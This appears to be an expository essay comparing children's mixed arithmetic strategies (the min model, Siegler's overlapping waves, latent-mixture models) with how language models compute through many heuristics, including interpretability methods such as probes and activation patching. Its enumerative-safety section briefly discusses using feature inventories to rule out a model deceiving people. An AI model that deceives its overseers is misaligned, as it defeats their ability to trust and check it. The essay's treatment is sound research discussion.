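# Strategy mixtures in human arithmetic and decision-making as a precedent for neural networks that compute with many heuristics

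## Strategies, heuristics and algorithms

In cognitive psychology a *strategy* is a procedure, or set of steps, that a person uses to solve a problem when other procedures are available. Mental arithmetic is a much-studied case. A child who has to work out 3 + 6 can reach 9 in at least four ways:

- Count everything from one. The child puts up three fingers, then six more, and counts the lot, which takes nine counts.
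- Count up from 6. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, spells out the child's thought as "6, 7, 8, 9". Psychologists call this the *min strategy*, because the number of steps equals the smaller (the minimum) of the two numbers.
- Recall that 3 + 6 is 9.
- Go through 3 + 7. The child knows that 3 + 7 makes 10 and that 6 is one less than 7, and so takes one off.

*Retrieval* is producing an answer from memory without computing it. Any other strategy is a *backup strategy*, used when retrieval fails. Siegler found that individual children know and use several of these strategies at the same age. Adults also have more than one way of making a decision or choosing a chess move, and cognitive scientists have spent some fifty years trying to explain minds that work this way. A similar question has come up about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, since *Arithmetic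 Without Algorithms* (2024) reported that they do arithmetic with a large collection of partial rules.

An *algorithm* is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its domain. Counting from one is an algorithm for adding whole numbers, and so is the min strategy. An algorithm can still produce a wrong answer if it is carried out incorrectly. In Siegler's computer simulation of children's addition, for example, every count has some chance of going wrong. A *heuristic* is a simple rule that uses part of the available information and works on some inputs but not all. For example, the heuristic "the answer has as many digits as the larger number" uses only the length of the numbers. It holds for 3 + 6 but fails for 6 + 7.

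A strategy is a procedure that is one option among several. It may be an algorithm or a heuristic, so the word "strategy" does not indicate how reliable the procedure is. Retrieval, for example, is only as reliable as the memories it depends on.

### One procedure per sum, or many rules at once

A child who solves one sum by counting and the next by remembering the answer is using a *strategy mixture*, in which one solver uses different strategies on different trials (single problems in an experiment), but only one at a time. Siegler's simulation works this way. The program picks a strategy and runs it. If it picks retrieval and the remembered answer is too weak to pass a threshold, it picks again, repeating this until it has an answer to state.

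In a *heuristic ensemble*, many heuristics act at once on the same input and their contributions add up to give one answer. An invented example shows how rules that cannot add might still get 3 + 6 right between them. Suppose a system has three rules, each of which gives one point to every answer that fits it:

| Rule | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number is odd and the other even, so the answer is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
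| One number is 6 and the other is between 1 and 4, so the answer is between 7 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both numbers are multiples of three, so the answer is too | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer 9 wins, although no single rule picks it out.

In a mixture, one procedure produces each answer, so a psychologist can sort the trials by strategy and study each group separately. Sorting helps much less with an ensemble, because all the rules may contribute to every answer, and a researcher has to separate their contributions within a single trial. The sources of error also differ, since a child who miscounts has made an error in one procedure, whereas an ensemble can give a wrong answer because several individually sensible rules add up in its favour.

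The border between mixtures and ensembles is probably less sharp than the definitions suggest. Even in Siegler's model of a mixture, retrieval draws on several candidate answers of different strengths. For example, the sum 5 + 3 is linked to 6, 7 and 9 as well as to 8. A mind could also conceivably choose between strategies by something like an ensemble. How much the difference matters for explanation is an open question, and much of what follows tests it.

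### When a full list stops being an explanation

If a child has four ways of adding, a list of them explains much of what the child does. But a complete list of the procedures that a mind or machine uses might not explain much if it contained four thousand partial rules, even if every entry were true. For example, a table of all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and a person could look up any of them without learning what carrying is.

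A complete list may also be impossible to write. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a neural network on a real computer has a finite number of possible internal states, N. There are 2<sup>N</sup> ways of grouping these states together, and each grouping is a possible property of the network. For N = 300 this is already about 10<sup>90</sup> properties, so a complete list exists in principle but may be too long for any scientist to use. However, the count includes every arbitrary grouping, and a trained network may depend on very few of them, so the argument shows only that listing could be hopeless.

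Even a manageable list of parts can miss a simpler description. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model counts characters to break lines of text. It describes the computation first as many separate pieces, then more simply as a single manifold (a smooth curve or surface). The description in pieces is true and worth having, but anyone who stops there is left with a needlessly complicated understanding, which the paper calls a "complexity tax". The paper presents the case only as an existence proof, because nobody yet has a general method for finding the simpler description.

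Cognitive scientists have tried four ways to explain human behaviour that comes from many strategies, beyond listing the strategies. A few mechanisms might produce all of them, in which case a theory of those mechanisms would be short. A theory might instead explain how people choose one strategy over another, or how they learned the strategies in the first place. Or the task itself may reward certain strategies so strongly that any competent solver would end up using them.

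These proposals answer different sorts of question, which a 1982 scheme by the vision scientist David Marr helps to separate. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes its three levels. The *computational* level covers what a system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the *implementational* level covers the hardware, such as neurons, that carries out the procedure. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis, not levels of organisation in which small parts make up bigger ones. The four ways of solving 3 + 6 are alike at the computational level, since each takes a pair of numbers to its sum, but they differ at the algorithmic level. Marr's "algorithm" covers any procedure, including heuristics, so it is broader than the sense defined above. A heuristic ensemble is awkward to describe even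 at the computational level, because if its rules fail on some sums, the system does not quite compute addition.

### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, trained to predict the next *token* of a text. A token is a word, a punctuation mark, a number, or part of a word or number. Given "3 + 6 =", the network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds its output to them. Layers contain *neurons*, units that combine many inputs into one number. A neuron's *activation* is the value of that number on a particular input, and researchers also use the word for the network's other internal values.

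After the last layer, every token in the vocabulary has an output score, or *logit*, which a standard formula converts into a probability. If z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i, the token's probability is e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup> over all tokens j, so a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. If the totals in the table above were logits, and those six answers were the only candidates, 9 would have a probability of about 52%. Neurons can raise or lower logits in roughly this additive way, which makes a heuristic ensemble possible in such a network.

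*Mechanistic interpretability* is the research field that tries to uncover the causal relationships and precise computations that turn a neural network's inputs into outputs (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024). One of its simpler tools is the *linear probe*, a small statistical model that tries to predict some property of the input from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Probes can mislead by recovering a property that the network has not yet computed. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on the field's goals, gives the example of an image network with detectors for dog snouts, fur and eyes. A probe will find a "dog detector" in that layer because those parts together predict a dog's head so well, even if the network only combines them later. It is especially easy to be misled in this way about addition. If a layer represents 3 and 6 in a suitable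 form, a probe can add them with its own weights and output 9 before the network has added anything.

Researchers therefore need *causal interventions*, in which they change part of the network's internal activity or remove it (*ablation*) and observe the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which replaces an activation with zero, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

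*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), an explanation for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt to get the normal answer, "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, overwriting the activation at one layer and position with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the Eiffel Tower answer in the new context.

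A part of a network can matter even when changing it doesn't affect the answer, although *PatchLens* concludes in that case that the relevant information was somewhere else. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a network gives the right answer only when parts A and B both work. If both hold wrong values, restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still wrong. Spoiling A in a run where both parts work does show that A matters. If either part is enough by itself, spoiling A does nothing, because B still works, while restoring A when both are wrong repairs the answer. Restoring therefore tests whether a part is *sufficient* for the behaviour and spoiling tests whether it is *necessary*, and neither result implies the other.

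Real networks do contain spare parts that become active when a researcher removes the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the spares compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits. An ensemble without spares raises a similar difficulty. In the table, 9 would still win if a researcher deleted either of the first two rules, but deleting the third would leave 7 and 9 tied. Someone who looked only at the final answer would conclude that two of the three rules do nothing. The scores would give a better idea of each rule's contribution.

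Patching also finds only the parts of a network that respond to differences between the two prompts. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching can locate parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it misses any part that registers "political leader" in both. Similarly, comparing 3 + 6 with 3 + 5 could find parts that respond to the second number but miss those that mark the problem as addition.

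### Enumerative safety

Some researchers have hoped to show that a neural network is safe by inspecting every one of its *features*, the properties it represents internally, such as "this text is in French". This hope is called *enumerative safety*. A network probably has far more features than neurons, because it can store many features in overlapping patterns over the same neurons, an arrangement called *superposition*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents a method for separating overlapping features. It describes the goal as an "ambitious dream" of explaining a model's computations in human-understandable terms using all its features, and so gaining assurance that the model will not deceive people or do other dangerous things.

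Tests measure how a model behaves on the inputs that someone thought to try, so a developer who wants to claim that a model will never lie needs a way to cover the rest. Olah suggests that a complete set of features might provide one, because researchers could enumerate the features and in some sense cover all of the model's behaviour. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, a section of an AI safety textbook, locates the risk in high-level behaviour more often than in individual features, which is an objection in principle to relying on an inventory. The objection seems right, though limited. A model that can follow a detective story presumably needs some representation of deceit, so finding one is weak evidence that the model itself deceives. The invented adding system also shows how an answer can depend on a total that no single entry in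 the list contains. An inventory would therefore need to include an account of how its items combine.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that researchers can now build very large dictionaries of features, but that these are not yet a reliable inventory of what a trained model contains. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind had moved from pursuing complete understanding to work that it can check against concrete safety tasks on today's models.

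Olah also considers the possibility that the list is too long for anyone to understand. He hopes that the features have an organisation of their own, because a person can understand a large database by its structure without reading every entry. Features often seem to come in families that vary along some dimension, such as detectors for the same shape at many angles. Most of his examples come from image networks, and he blames superposition for the difficulty of finding similar order in language models. He does point to language model neurons that appear to stand for "token X in language Y", which would make a family with two variables.

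## How averaged data hide a mixture of strategies

For about fifteen years, psychologists widely accepted that first and second graders add small numbers only by counting up from the larger number. Their evidence was a pattern in solution times averaged over many trials. The pattern was real, but a mixture of several strategies can produce almost the same averages as a single strategy.

### The min model

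Groen and Parkman published the theory, known as the *min model*, in 1972. The time t that a child takes to solve m + n is

t = a + b × min(m, n)

where min(m, n) is the smaller number, b is the time for one count, and a covers everything else, such as reading the problem and pressing a button. The sum 3 + 6 should take a + 3b and the sum 8 + 1 only a + b. So 8 + 1 should be faster than 4 + 2, although its answer is larger, and this holds whatever the exact values of a and b.

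The model goes back to a dissertation. Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, pictured the child as using a mental counter, which can start at any number and then go up one step at a time. This gives five possible procedures:

| Counting starts at | Counts needed for m + n | Counts for 3 + 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Both numbers together | 9 |
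| The first number | The second number | 6 |
| The second number | The first number | 3 |
| The smaller number | The larger number | 6 |
| The larger number (min strategy) | The smaller number | 3 |

Groen gave 37 first graders all 55 sums with answers up to 9, on each of five days. The children saw each sum on a screen and pressed one of ten numbered buttons. He treated the first day as practice and averaged each child's times for correct answers over the other four days. The min model gave the best statistically significant fit for 20 children. Counting from zero fitted one other child best, and none of the five procedures fitted the remaining 16. The children's teachers had not taught any of the five procedures.

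Groen and Parkman's 1972 study used a similar task. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) recounts that the smaller number was the best predictor of first graders' times. Each extra unit added about 0.41 seconds, which is a believable time for a six-year-old to count one step. For adults the figure was 0.02 seconds, which Groen and Parkman thought too fast for counting. Children answered ties such as 3 + 3 quickly however large the numbers were, so Groen and Parkman suggested that they retrieve these answers from memory. According to Siegler, later studies confirmed that times rise in a straight line with the smaller number, both for groups and for individual children, in Europe and North America, and in standard and special education.

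But the min model had mainly beaten other counting models. Widaman, Geary and colleagues (1989), in *A Componential Model for Mental Addition*, point out that its fit equally supports one version of a quite different theory, in which people join two lengths along an internal number line. Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Counting Models for Performance Data Addition Facts*, tested the five procedures on 30 first graders and had already noted that a model in which children look up answers in a mental table could make exactly the same predictions as the min model. They also warned that their equation for averaged times holds only if all the children use the same type of solution. They wrote that the fit would be affected if the children did not, but the fit turned out to be a weak check on this assumption.

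### Sorting the trials by strategy

In 1987 Siegler published a study of simple addition in kindergarteners, first graders and second graders. He measured solution times and also asked the children how they had solved the problems. When he averaged over all trials, he got the familiar result that times rose linearly with the smaller number. From these averages alone, he would have concluded that the children consistently used the min strategy.

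But the children reported using five strategies, and most children reported using at least three. They said they had used the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

Siegler then split the solution times by the strategy the child reported on each trial. On the min trials, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, where 100% means perfect prediction and 0% means doing no better than guessing the average time for every problem. It fitted these trials better than it fitted his full data set or the data of earlier studies. For every other reported strategy, it explained less than 40%. So the min model seems to describe the min strategy well, and children do use that strategy, but it does not describe how they add in general.

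An invented example shows how the averages can mislead. Suppose that a child uses retrieval, the min strategy and counting from one on a third of trials each. Retrieval always takes 1 second. The other two strategies take 1 second plus half a second per count. If the larger number is always 6, the times in seconds are:

| Strategy | 6 + 1 | 6 + 2 | 6 + 3 | 6 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
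| Min strategy | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Counting from one | 4.50 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 3.33 |

For a larger number L and a smaller number s, the average is 1 + L/6 + s/3. It rises by a third of a second for each unit of s. None of the three strategies has that slope, since retrieval has a slope of zero and the other two have a slope of half a second. A researcher who fitted the min model to the bottom row would get a perfect fit but would be wrong about the strategy on two thirds of the trials. He would also conclude that the child needs 2 seconds for everything except counting and a third of a second per count, when the true figures are 1 second and half a second.

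The effect also appears when the larger number varies. In Groen's 55 problems, the smaller number and the sum tend to rise together. Groen worked out that if children counted everything from one, their average times at each value of the smaller number would still lie close to a straight line, with a slope about equal to the time for one count. But the times for individual problems would scatter widely around that line, so the sum would predict them better than the smaller number would.

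Real mixtures also change from problem to problem. Siegler found that children use the min strategy most often when the smaller number is very small and the two numbers are far apart. They tend to retrieve answers when both numbers are small and to count from one when both are large. Because of these shifts, average times can rise in a straight line with the smaller number, as the min strategy predicts, even if a child never uses that strategy. Suppose that the child in the example only retrieves or counts from one, and counts on 10% of trials for 6 + 1, 20% for 6 + 2, 30% for 6 + 3 and 40% for 6 + 4. The average times are then 1.35, 1.80, 2.35 and 3.00 seconds, and a straight line explains over 99% of the variance in them.

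### Why analysing each person separately is not enough

Groen distrusted group averages, so he analysed each child's data separately. Among the 20 children whom the min model fitted, it explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in each child's times. When he pooled the same children's times, it explained 57%. The pooled figure is probably higher because averaging cancels out random variation, so it doesn't show that the model describes the group better than the individual children. The pooled slope was 0.34 seconds per count, while the children's own slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.73.

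Groen also tried assuming that the children had memorised the ties from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4, which raised the 57% to 76%. The revised model was already a modest strategy mixture, but it assigned one fixed strategy to each problem.

Averages can also misrepresent how individual adults add. In *Cognitive Processing Strategies for Complex Addition* (1985), Widaman, Geary and colleagues tested 22 students twice, a week apart. The min model best fit the group's average times for single-digit sums in both sessions, but it best fit only 13 students individually in the first session and 12 in the second. Only 11 students had the same best-fitting model in both sessions.

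Fitting a separate line to each person avoids averaging over people, but it still averages over that person's trials. Since most of the children in Siegler's study reported using three or more strategies, one child's average can be as misleading as the group's.

### Learning curves

Averaging causes the same problem in curves that show how people improve with practice. Suppose ten learners each switch from always being wrong to always being right, the first on trial 1, the second on trial 2, and so on up to trial 10. The group's proportion of correct answers then rises in a straight line from 10% on trial 1 to 100% on trial 10. This looks like gradual learning, even though each learner improved all at once. The shape of the curve depends entirely on when the learners switched, so if most of them had switched around trial 5, it would be S-shaped instead.

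Siegler and Eric Jenkins found that children can discover the same strategy at widely different times. They gave four- and five-year-olds who showed no knowledge of the min strategy seven problems a day for about 30 sessions, and looked for the exact trial on which each child discovered it. Seven of the nine children discovered it, some within the first five sessions and others between the 25th and the 30th. A graph of the proportion of children who had discovered the strategy would climb slowly over the whole study, even though each discovery happened on a particular trial. An individual child's use of the strategy could still have grown gradually after the discovery.

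Averaging can also distort the curves of people who do improve smoothly. Suppose that each practice session removes half of one learner's remaining excess time (the time above their eventual best) and a tenth of another learner's. Both learners' curves are then exponential. If they start with the same excess, their average excess falls by 30% in the first session but by only about 10% in the eleventh, because by then the fast learner has almost no excess left. The pair's proportional rate of improvement therefore seems to slow, although each person's rate is constant.

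With enough learners, the average can have a different mathematical form from every curve that went into it. Let a learner's excess time after an amount of practice t be e<sup>−rt</sup>, where r is that learner's rate. If the rates are spread over the group with density e<sup>−r</sup>, the group's average is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−r</sup> e<sup>−rt</sup> dr = 1/(1 + t)

which is a power function of 1 + t. A "power law of practice", on which solution time falls as a power of the amount of practice, could therefore appear in group data even if every individual followed an exponential curve. To find out which law describes a person, a researcher has to look at individual curves, and at strategies within them, since a person's time may also fall because they have switched to a faster strategy.

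### Can children report their own strategies?

Siegler's argument depends on what the children told him, and Groen had rejected that kind of evidence twenty years earlier. Groen worried that thinking aloud might change how a child solves a problem, and that young children might say nothing useful or something totally misleading. More elaborate questioning could elicit more information but also increase the risk of unconsciously prompting them. He cited an experiment by Verplanck in which rewards could shape what people did and how they explained it almost independently.

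Siegler and Jenkins asked children how they had solved each problem after they finished it, so the children didn't have to talk and add at the same time. But a child who expects the question might still choose a strategy that is easy to explain.

The best answer to the charge that the children's reports are unreliable is that they match the solution times. The min model fitted the trials labelled "min" far better than the others. If the children had named strategies at random, it should have fitted both sets about equally well. The reports must therefore contain a good deal of information about what the children did.

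Children are not always right about which strategy they used. Some children in the study with Jenkins said that they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. The researchers could catch such mistakes because they used both videotape and the child's statement to identify the strategy. Such mistakes put min trials in the wrong group, so they would tend to blur the contrast that Siegler found rather than create it.

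The questions may have changed the children's behaviour, and this is harder to rule out. Siegler's pooled times showed the same straight line as earlier studies, but very different mixtures of strategies can produce such a line, so the match is only weak evidence that the questions had little effect. A better test would give the same problems to children who have to explain themselves and children who don't, and compare the full spread of their times and errors.

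### Recovering strategies without reports

A *latent-mixture model* tries to infer the strategies from performance alone ("latent" means hidden). The researcher lists the possible strategies and works out what times each would produce on each problem. If the child uses strategy k on a proportion π<sub>k</sub> of trials, and f<sub>k</sub>(t) is the probability density of time t under that strategy, the density of t overall is

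p(t) = π<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub>(t) + π<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub>(t) + π<sub>3</sub>f<sub>3</sub>(t) + …

A computer searches for the proportions and timings that make the observed times most probable. The probability that strategy k produced an answer that took time t is then π<sub>k</sub>f<sub>k</sub>(t)/p(t).

Suppose the times of the child with three equally common strategies follow a bell curve around each value in the table, with a standard deviation of half a second. If 6 + 3 takes 2.3 seconds, the probability that the child used the min strategy is about 96%. If 6 + 1 takes 1.25 seconds, retrieval and the min strategy are equally likely, because that time is halfway between their averages. With many trials, the researcher could estimate how often the child uses each strategy, but could not tell which one produced the 1.25-second answer.

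No amount of timing data can separate two strategies that produce exactly the same times, and Suppes and Groen thought that looking up answers in a mental table could produce the same times as the min strategy. The model will also assign trials to the wrong strategies if the researcher has left one off the list. Groen noted that response times are almost always highly skewed, and a model that assumes symmetrical bell curves might mistake one strategy with skewed times for two, a fast one and a slow one. Because the method assumes that one strategy produced each answer, it does not apply directly to a heuristic ensemble.

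A researcher can often tell strategies apart more easily by choosing problems on which they should take very different times. Siegler and Jenkins gave children sums such as 24 + 3 to encourage them to use the min strategy. The same sums would work well here, because counting from one takes 27 counts and the min strategy takes three.

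## Overlapping waves in children's strategy use

Once psychologists could sort a child's trials by strategy, they could track how the mixture changed as the child learned. Siegler proposed in 1996 that strategies come and go like overlapping waves. A child discovers a strategy, uses it more and more, then gradually gives it up for a better one. At any stage of learning, the child uses several strategies.

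Fazio, DeWolf and Siegler (2016), in *Strategy Use and Strategy Choice in Fraction Magnitude Comparison*, describe *overlapping waves theory*, in which a person may solve the same problem in two different ways, even in one session. People's choices are also *adaptive*, meaning they tend to pick strategies that combine speed and accuracy well on the problem at hand. A kindergartener will often recall the answer to 2 + 1 but count for 4 + 3, where recall would be inaccurate. People improve by discovering better strategies, relying more on the better ones they already know, choosing more suitably for each problem, and carrying out their strategies better.

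An invented example shows what each change can do. Half of a child's problems have small numbers and half have large ones. Retrieval gives the right answer on 90% of the small problems and 40% of the large ones, while counting is right 80% of the time on both. At first the child uses retrieval on half of the problems of each size and counting on the rest.

| Change | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No change | 72.5% |
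| The child discovers a strategy that is right 95% of the time and uses it on a fifth of problems, splitting the rest equally | 77% |
| The child counts on 80% of problems of each kind | 77% |
| The child retrieves on all small problems and counts on all large ones | 85% |
| The child's counting becomes 90% accurate | 77.5% |

Choosing better between the strategies helps most here, although the child still uses each one on half of all problems. A researcher who recorded only how often the child used each strategy would see no change.

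### What would count against the theory

Stage theories, of which Jean Piaget's is the best known, hold that a child at a given stage has one characteristic way of thinking about a task and later moves to a better one. Stage theorists can accept that children mix strategies temporarily between stages. Siegler holds that mixing strategies is normal at every age, even after a child has learned a better strategy.

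Trial-by-trial records could therefore refute him. They might show that most children use one strategy for months and then switch permanently to another, so that the waves overlap only when researchers pool children who switched at different ages. Or they might show that children use a strategy as often on problems where it works badly as on those where it works well.

The claim about four changes is much harder to refute. A child's accuracy depends on how often the child uses each strategy on each kind of problem, and how often that strategy gives the right answer there. Accuracy can change only if one of these frequencies changes or the child adds a new strategy, so the four changes are a nearly complete list by arithmetic alone. Researchers can still measure how much each change contributes.

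### Watching children discover the min strategy

To find out whether one child's strategies overlap, researchers have to observe the child while those strategies are changing. *Variability in Single Digit Addition Problem-Solving Speed Over Time Identifies Typical, Delay* (Reeve, Gray and colleagues, 2018) describes the *microgenetic method*, in which researchers observe children many times, from the beginning of a change until their strategy use is fairly stable, and analyse every trial. Yearly tests would miss any strategy that a child picked up and dropped between them. But so many sessions per child usually mean a small sample, and the practice children get in the sessions may speed up the change being studied.

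The 1989 study in which Siegler and Jenkins watched for the min strategy is a classic example. Jones and VanLehn (1991), in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*, give its size as eight children, where Siegler's earlier summary had nine, and say that each child solved about 15 spoken problems a week for 11 weeks. The researchers told the children whether each answer was right and gave a gold star if it was. As far as they could determine, the children's schools taught only the first of these ways of counting during that time:

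| Strategy | What the child counts for 2 + 4 |
|---|---|
| Sum strategy (the school method) | "1, 2", then "1, 2, 3, 4", then all the fingers: "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6" |
| Shortcut sum | "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6", once, while raising the fingers |
| Counting up from the first number | "2", then "3, 4, 5, 6" |
| Min strategy | "4", then "5, 6" |

All eight children invented the shortcut sum, and seven went on to discover the min strategy, without help from the experimenter. They mostly discovered it on ordinary problems such as 2 + 5 and 4 + 1, and some had already solved the same problem correctly by another method. They took longer than usual on the discovery trial and on the problems just before it, but error rates did not indicate that these problems were especially hard.

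Some children could explain the new strategy the first time they used it, and one called it a "smart answer". Others denied having used it. The children who seemed aware of the strategy later used it on about 60% of the trials on which they counted, and the others on less than 10%. Awareness may have helped them reuse it, but children who understood counting better might also have been more likely both to notice the strategy and to reuse it. An experiment by Crowley and Siegler, in *Explanation and Generalization in Young Children's Strategy Learning*, supports a direct benefit. Explanations helped children keep using a new strategy when older ones competed with it, and the experimenter's explanations worked as well as the children's own.

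In the eighth week, Siegler and Jenkins introduced sums with one large number, such as 2 + 23. Children who had already discovered the min strategy then used it much more, both on these sums and on the ordinary ones that followed. The large-number sums had little effect on children who had not discovered it. Jones and VanLehn write that no child first used the min strategy on such a problem, but the list of first uses they quote includes 1 + 24, so one child apparently did.

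### Discovery without getting stuck

Many theories of learning start from an *impasse*, where the learner has a goal but doesn't know how to reach it. The learner somehow finds a way and remembers it. These children were not at an impasse, because they could already solve the problems.

Jones and VanLehn offer a different account of the discoveries, based on a computer program called GIPS rather than a new coding of the videotapes. The program starts with the school method. Each step has conditions, so that GIPS at first stops counting the first hand only when its count equals the first number. It records which facts hold when a step succeeds, and sometimes tries the step before all the conditions are met. It reaches the min strategy in three moves:

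1. The number of raised fingers always matches the count, so GIPS starts to stop when the fingers are right, whatever the count. It then no longer resets the count to zero before the second hand, and the count runs straight on. This is the shortcut sum.
2. The count on the second hand now disagrees with the fingers. In 2 + 4, for example, the first finger of the second hand goes with "three". Jones and VanLehn suppose that this mismatch causes mistakes, and they made GIPS fail on some trials when the larger number was on the second hand. The program learns to put the larger number first.
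3. GIPS tries to finish the first hand before raising any fingers. This works, because it can simply count on from the larger number, and the result is the min strategy. When GIPS tries the same thing on the second hand, it fails.

The program has no principles of addition and relies on feedback about whether its answers are right. Jones and VanLehn think such feedback may explain how children avoid bad strategies without an innate understanding of addition, since Siegler and Jenkins's children were also told whether each answer was right. But the children might also have understood addition, so the study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

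GIPS matches the children's path better than HPM, an earlier program by Neches that finds and removes wasted work in its own procedures. HPM has to pass through two intermediate strategies. One never appeared in the children's data, and the other appeared six times, all in one child who had already discovered the min strategy. However, Jones and VanLehn built into GIPS both the mistakes on the second hand and the habit of counting whenever a finger goes up, and they did not model how the new strategy gradually spreads. GIPS shows that a learner could reach the min strategy without an impasse, but it does not show that children reach it this way.

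Harder problems may still encourage discovery. Grupe and Bray (1997), in *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, followed 27 children in two sessions a week for 12 weeks. Each session had six problems with two small numbers, three with one larger number, and three with a number above 10. The children discovered the min strategy equally often on all three kinds. Since there were twice as many small problems, a child was about twice as likely to discover the strategy on any given harder problem. In Siegler and Jenkins's study, 71% of the discoveries came on small problems, but that is only five children out of seven. Grupe and Bray found that children answered correctly on at least 78% of discovery trials, so they were rarely stuck. The larger numbers probably gave them more reason to find a shorter method.

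### Old strategies after better ones

The children who were aware of the min strategy still counted in other ways on about 40% of their counting trials. The child who counted up from the first number started doing so only after discovering the min strategy, which is more efficient. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the staircase model, in which children replace each strategy with a better one.

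Adults also keep many strategies. Fazio and colleagues asked 19 students at a highly selective university which of two fractions was larger, on 48 problems. They answered 96% correctly and used an average of 11 strategies each, ranging from six to 15. One strategy was to notice that one fraction was above a half and the other below it. Since different pairs of fractions suit different methods, a large repertoire can be a sign of skill.

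At a community college, students who knew less mathematics often used flawed strategies. In another experiment, the researchers showed such students their own strategy, a correct alternative and an incorrect one, and asked which was best. Students who had used an incorrect strategy rarely switched to the correct one. Old strategies can therefore persist because people do not recognise a better one, whereas the children who still counted from one already knew the min strategy.

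*Learning in Waves* (Science News) describes a finding by Alibali's team that the children who learn best tend to express a variety of strategies in words and gestures. The variety might help them learn, or it might be a sign that their thinking has already begun to change.

### A statistical test on multiplication

Siegler's graph of the waves shows hypothetical data. Boom (2015), in *A new visualization and conceptualization of categorical longitudinal development*, calls the waves a metaphor and points out that group data cannot confirm them for individuals. In a long study of moral reasoning by Colby and colleagues, the group's use of five stages rose and fell over time, but this pattern, like an averaged learning curve, does not show how any one person changed.

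Van der Ven, Boom and colleagues (2012), in *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning*, therefore fitted a model that follows each child separately. They assessed 98 children who were learning single-digit multiplication, once a week for eight weeks. The strategies ran from guessing and other incorrect approaches through finger counting and repeated addition to retrieval. In the model, a child has a position f on a single scale of how advanced their strategies are. It changes steadily over the weeks t:

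f = a + bt

where the starting point a and the rate b differ from child to child. In simplified form, the probability that the child uses strategy j is

P(j) = Φ(τ<sub>j</sub> − f) − Φ(τ<sub>j−1</sub> − f)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and τ<sub>j</sub> is the threshold between strategy j and the next one up. For the lowest strategy the second term is 0, and for the highest the first term is 1. With three strategies and thresholds at 0 and 2, the model gives:

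| Child's position f | Lowest strategy | Middle strategy | Highest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |

The researchers concluded that the data confirmed overlapping waves. Children's strategies and accuracy were closely related at the start and in how fast they improved. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, predicted both.

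In this model, the middle strategy has to rise and then fall if a child advances far enough, so the waves are partly an assumption. Boom notes that the model's assumptions are also compatible with stage theories. But the data do determine how much the strategies overlap. If the thresholds were at 0 and 20, a child would use the middle strategy almost exclusively for a long stretch, which would look very much like a stage.

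The same kind of model did less well on a puzzle about gears. De Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, asked 66 eleven-year-olds which way the last gear in a chain would turn. Children could guess, trace the push from gear to gear, label the gears left and right in turn, skip every other gear, or use a rule about whether the number of gears was odd or even. Accuracy was 57% for guessing, 73% for tracing, 86% for labelling and 94% for each of the last two. The model's fit was unacceptable at first and improved after the researchers discarded one of the ten measurements and allowed two others to correlate, but one of the three measures of fit still missed their cut-off for a good fit. They acknowledge that they assumed the order of the strategies and could not strictly test it.

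### How much the waves explain

A graph of one strategy replacing another does not show what causes the change. In Siegler's framework, these causes are the sources of change, which are separate from its path, rate, breadth and variability. The idea of adaptive choice offers a partial explanation. If children weigh speed and accuracy, they should use the min strategy more when counting from one is very laborious. Sums such as 2 + 23 had this effect on children who already knew the strategy. A theory of how children discover strategies also needs a mechanism. Programs such as GIPS are attempts to provide one, and later simulations combine such a mechanism with a theory of choice.

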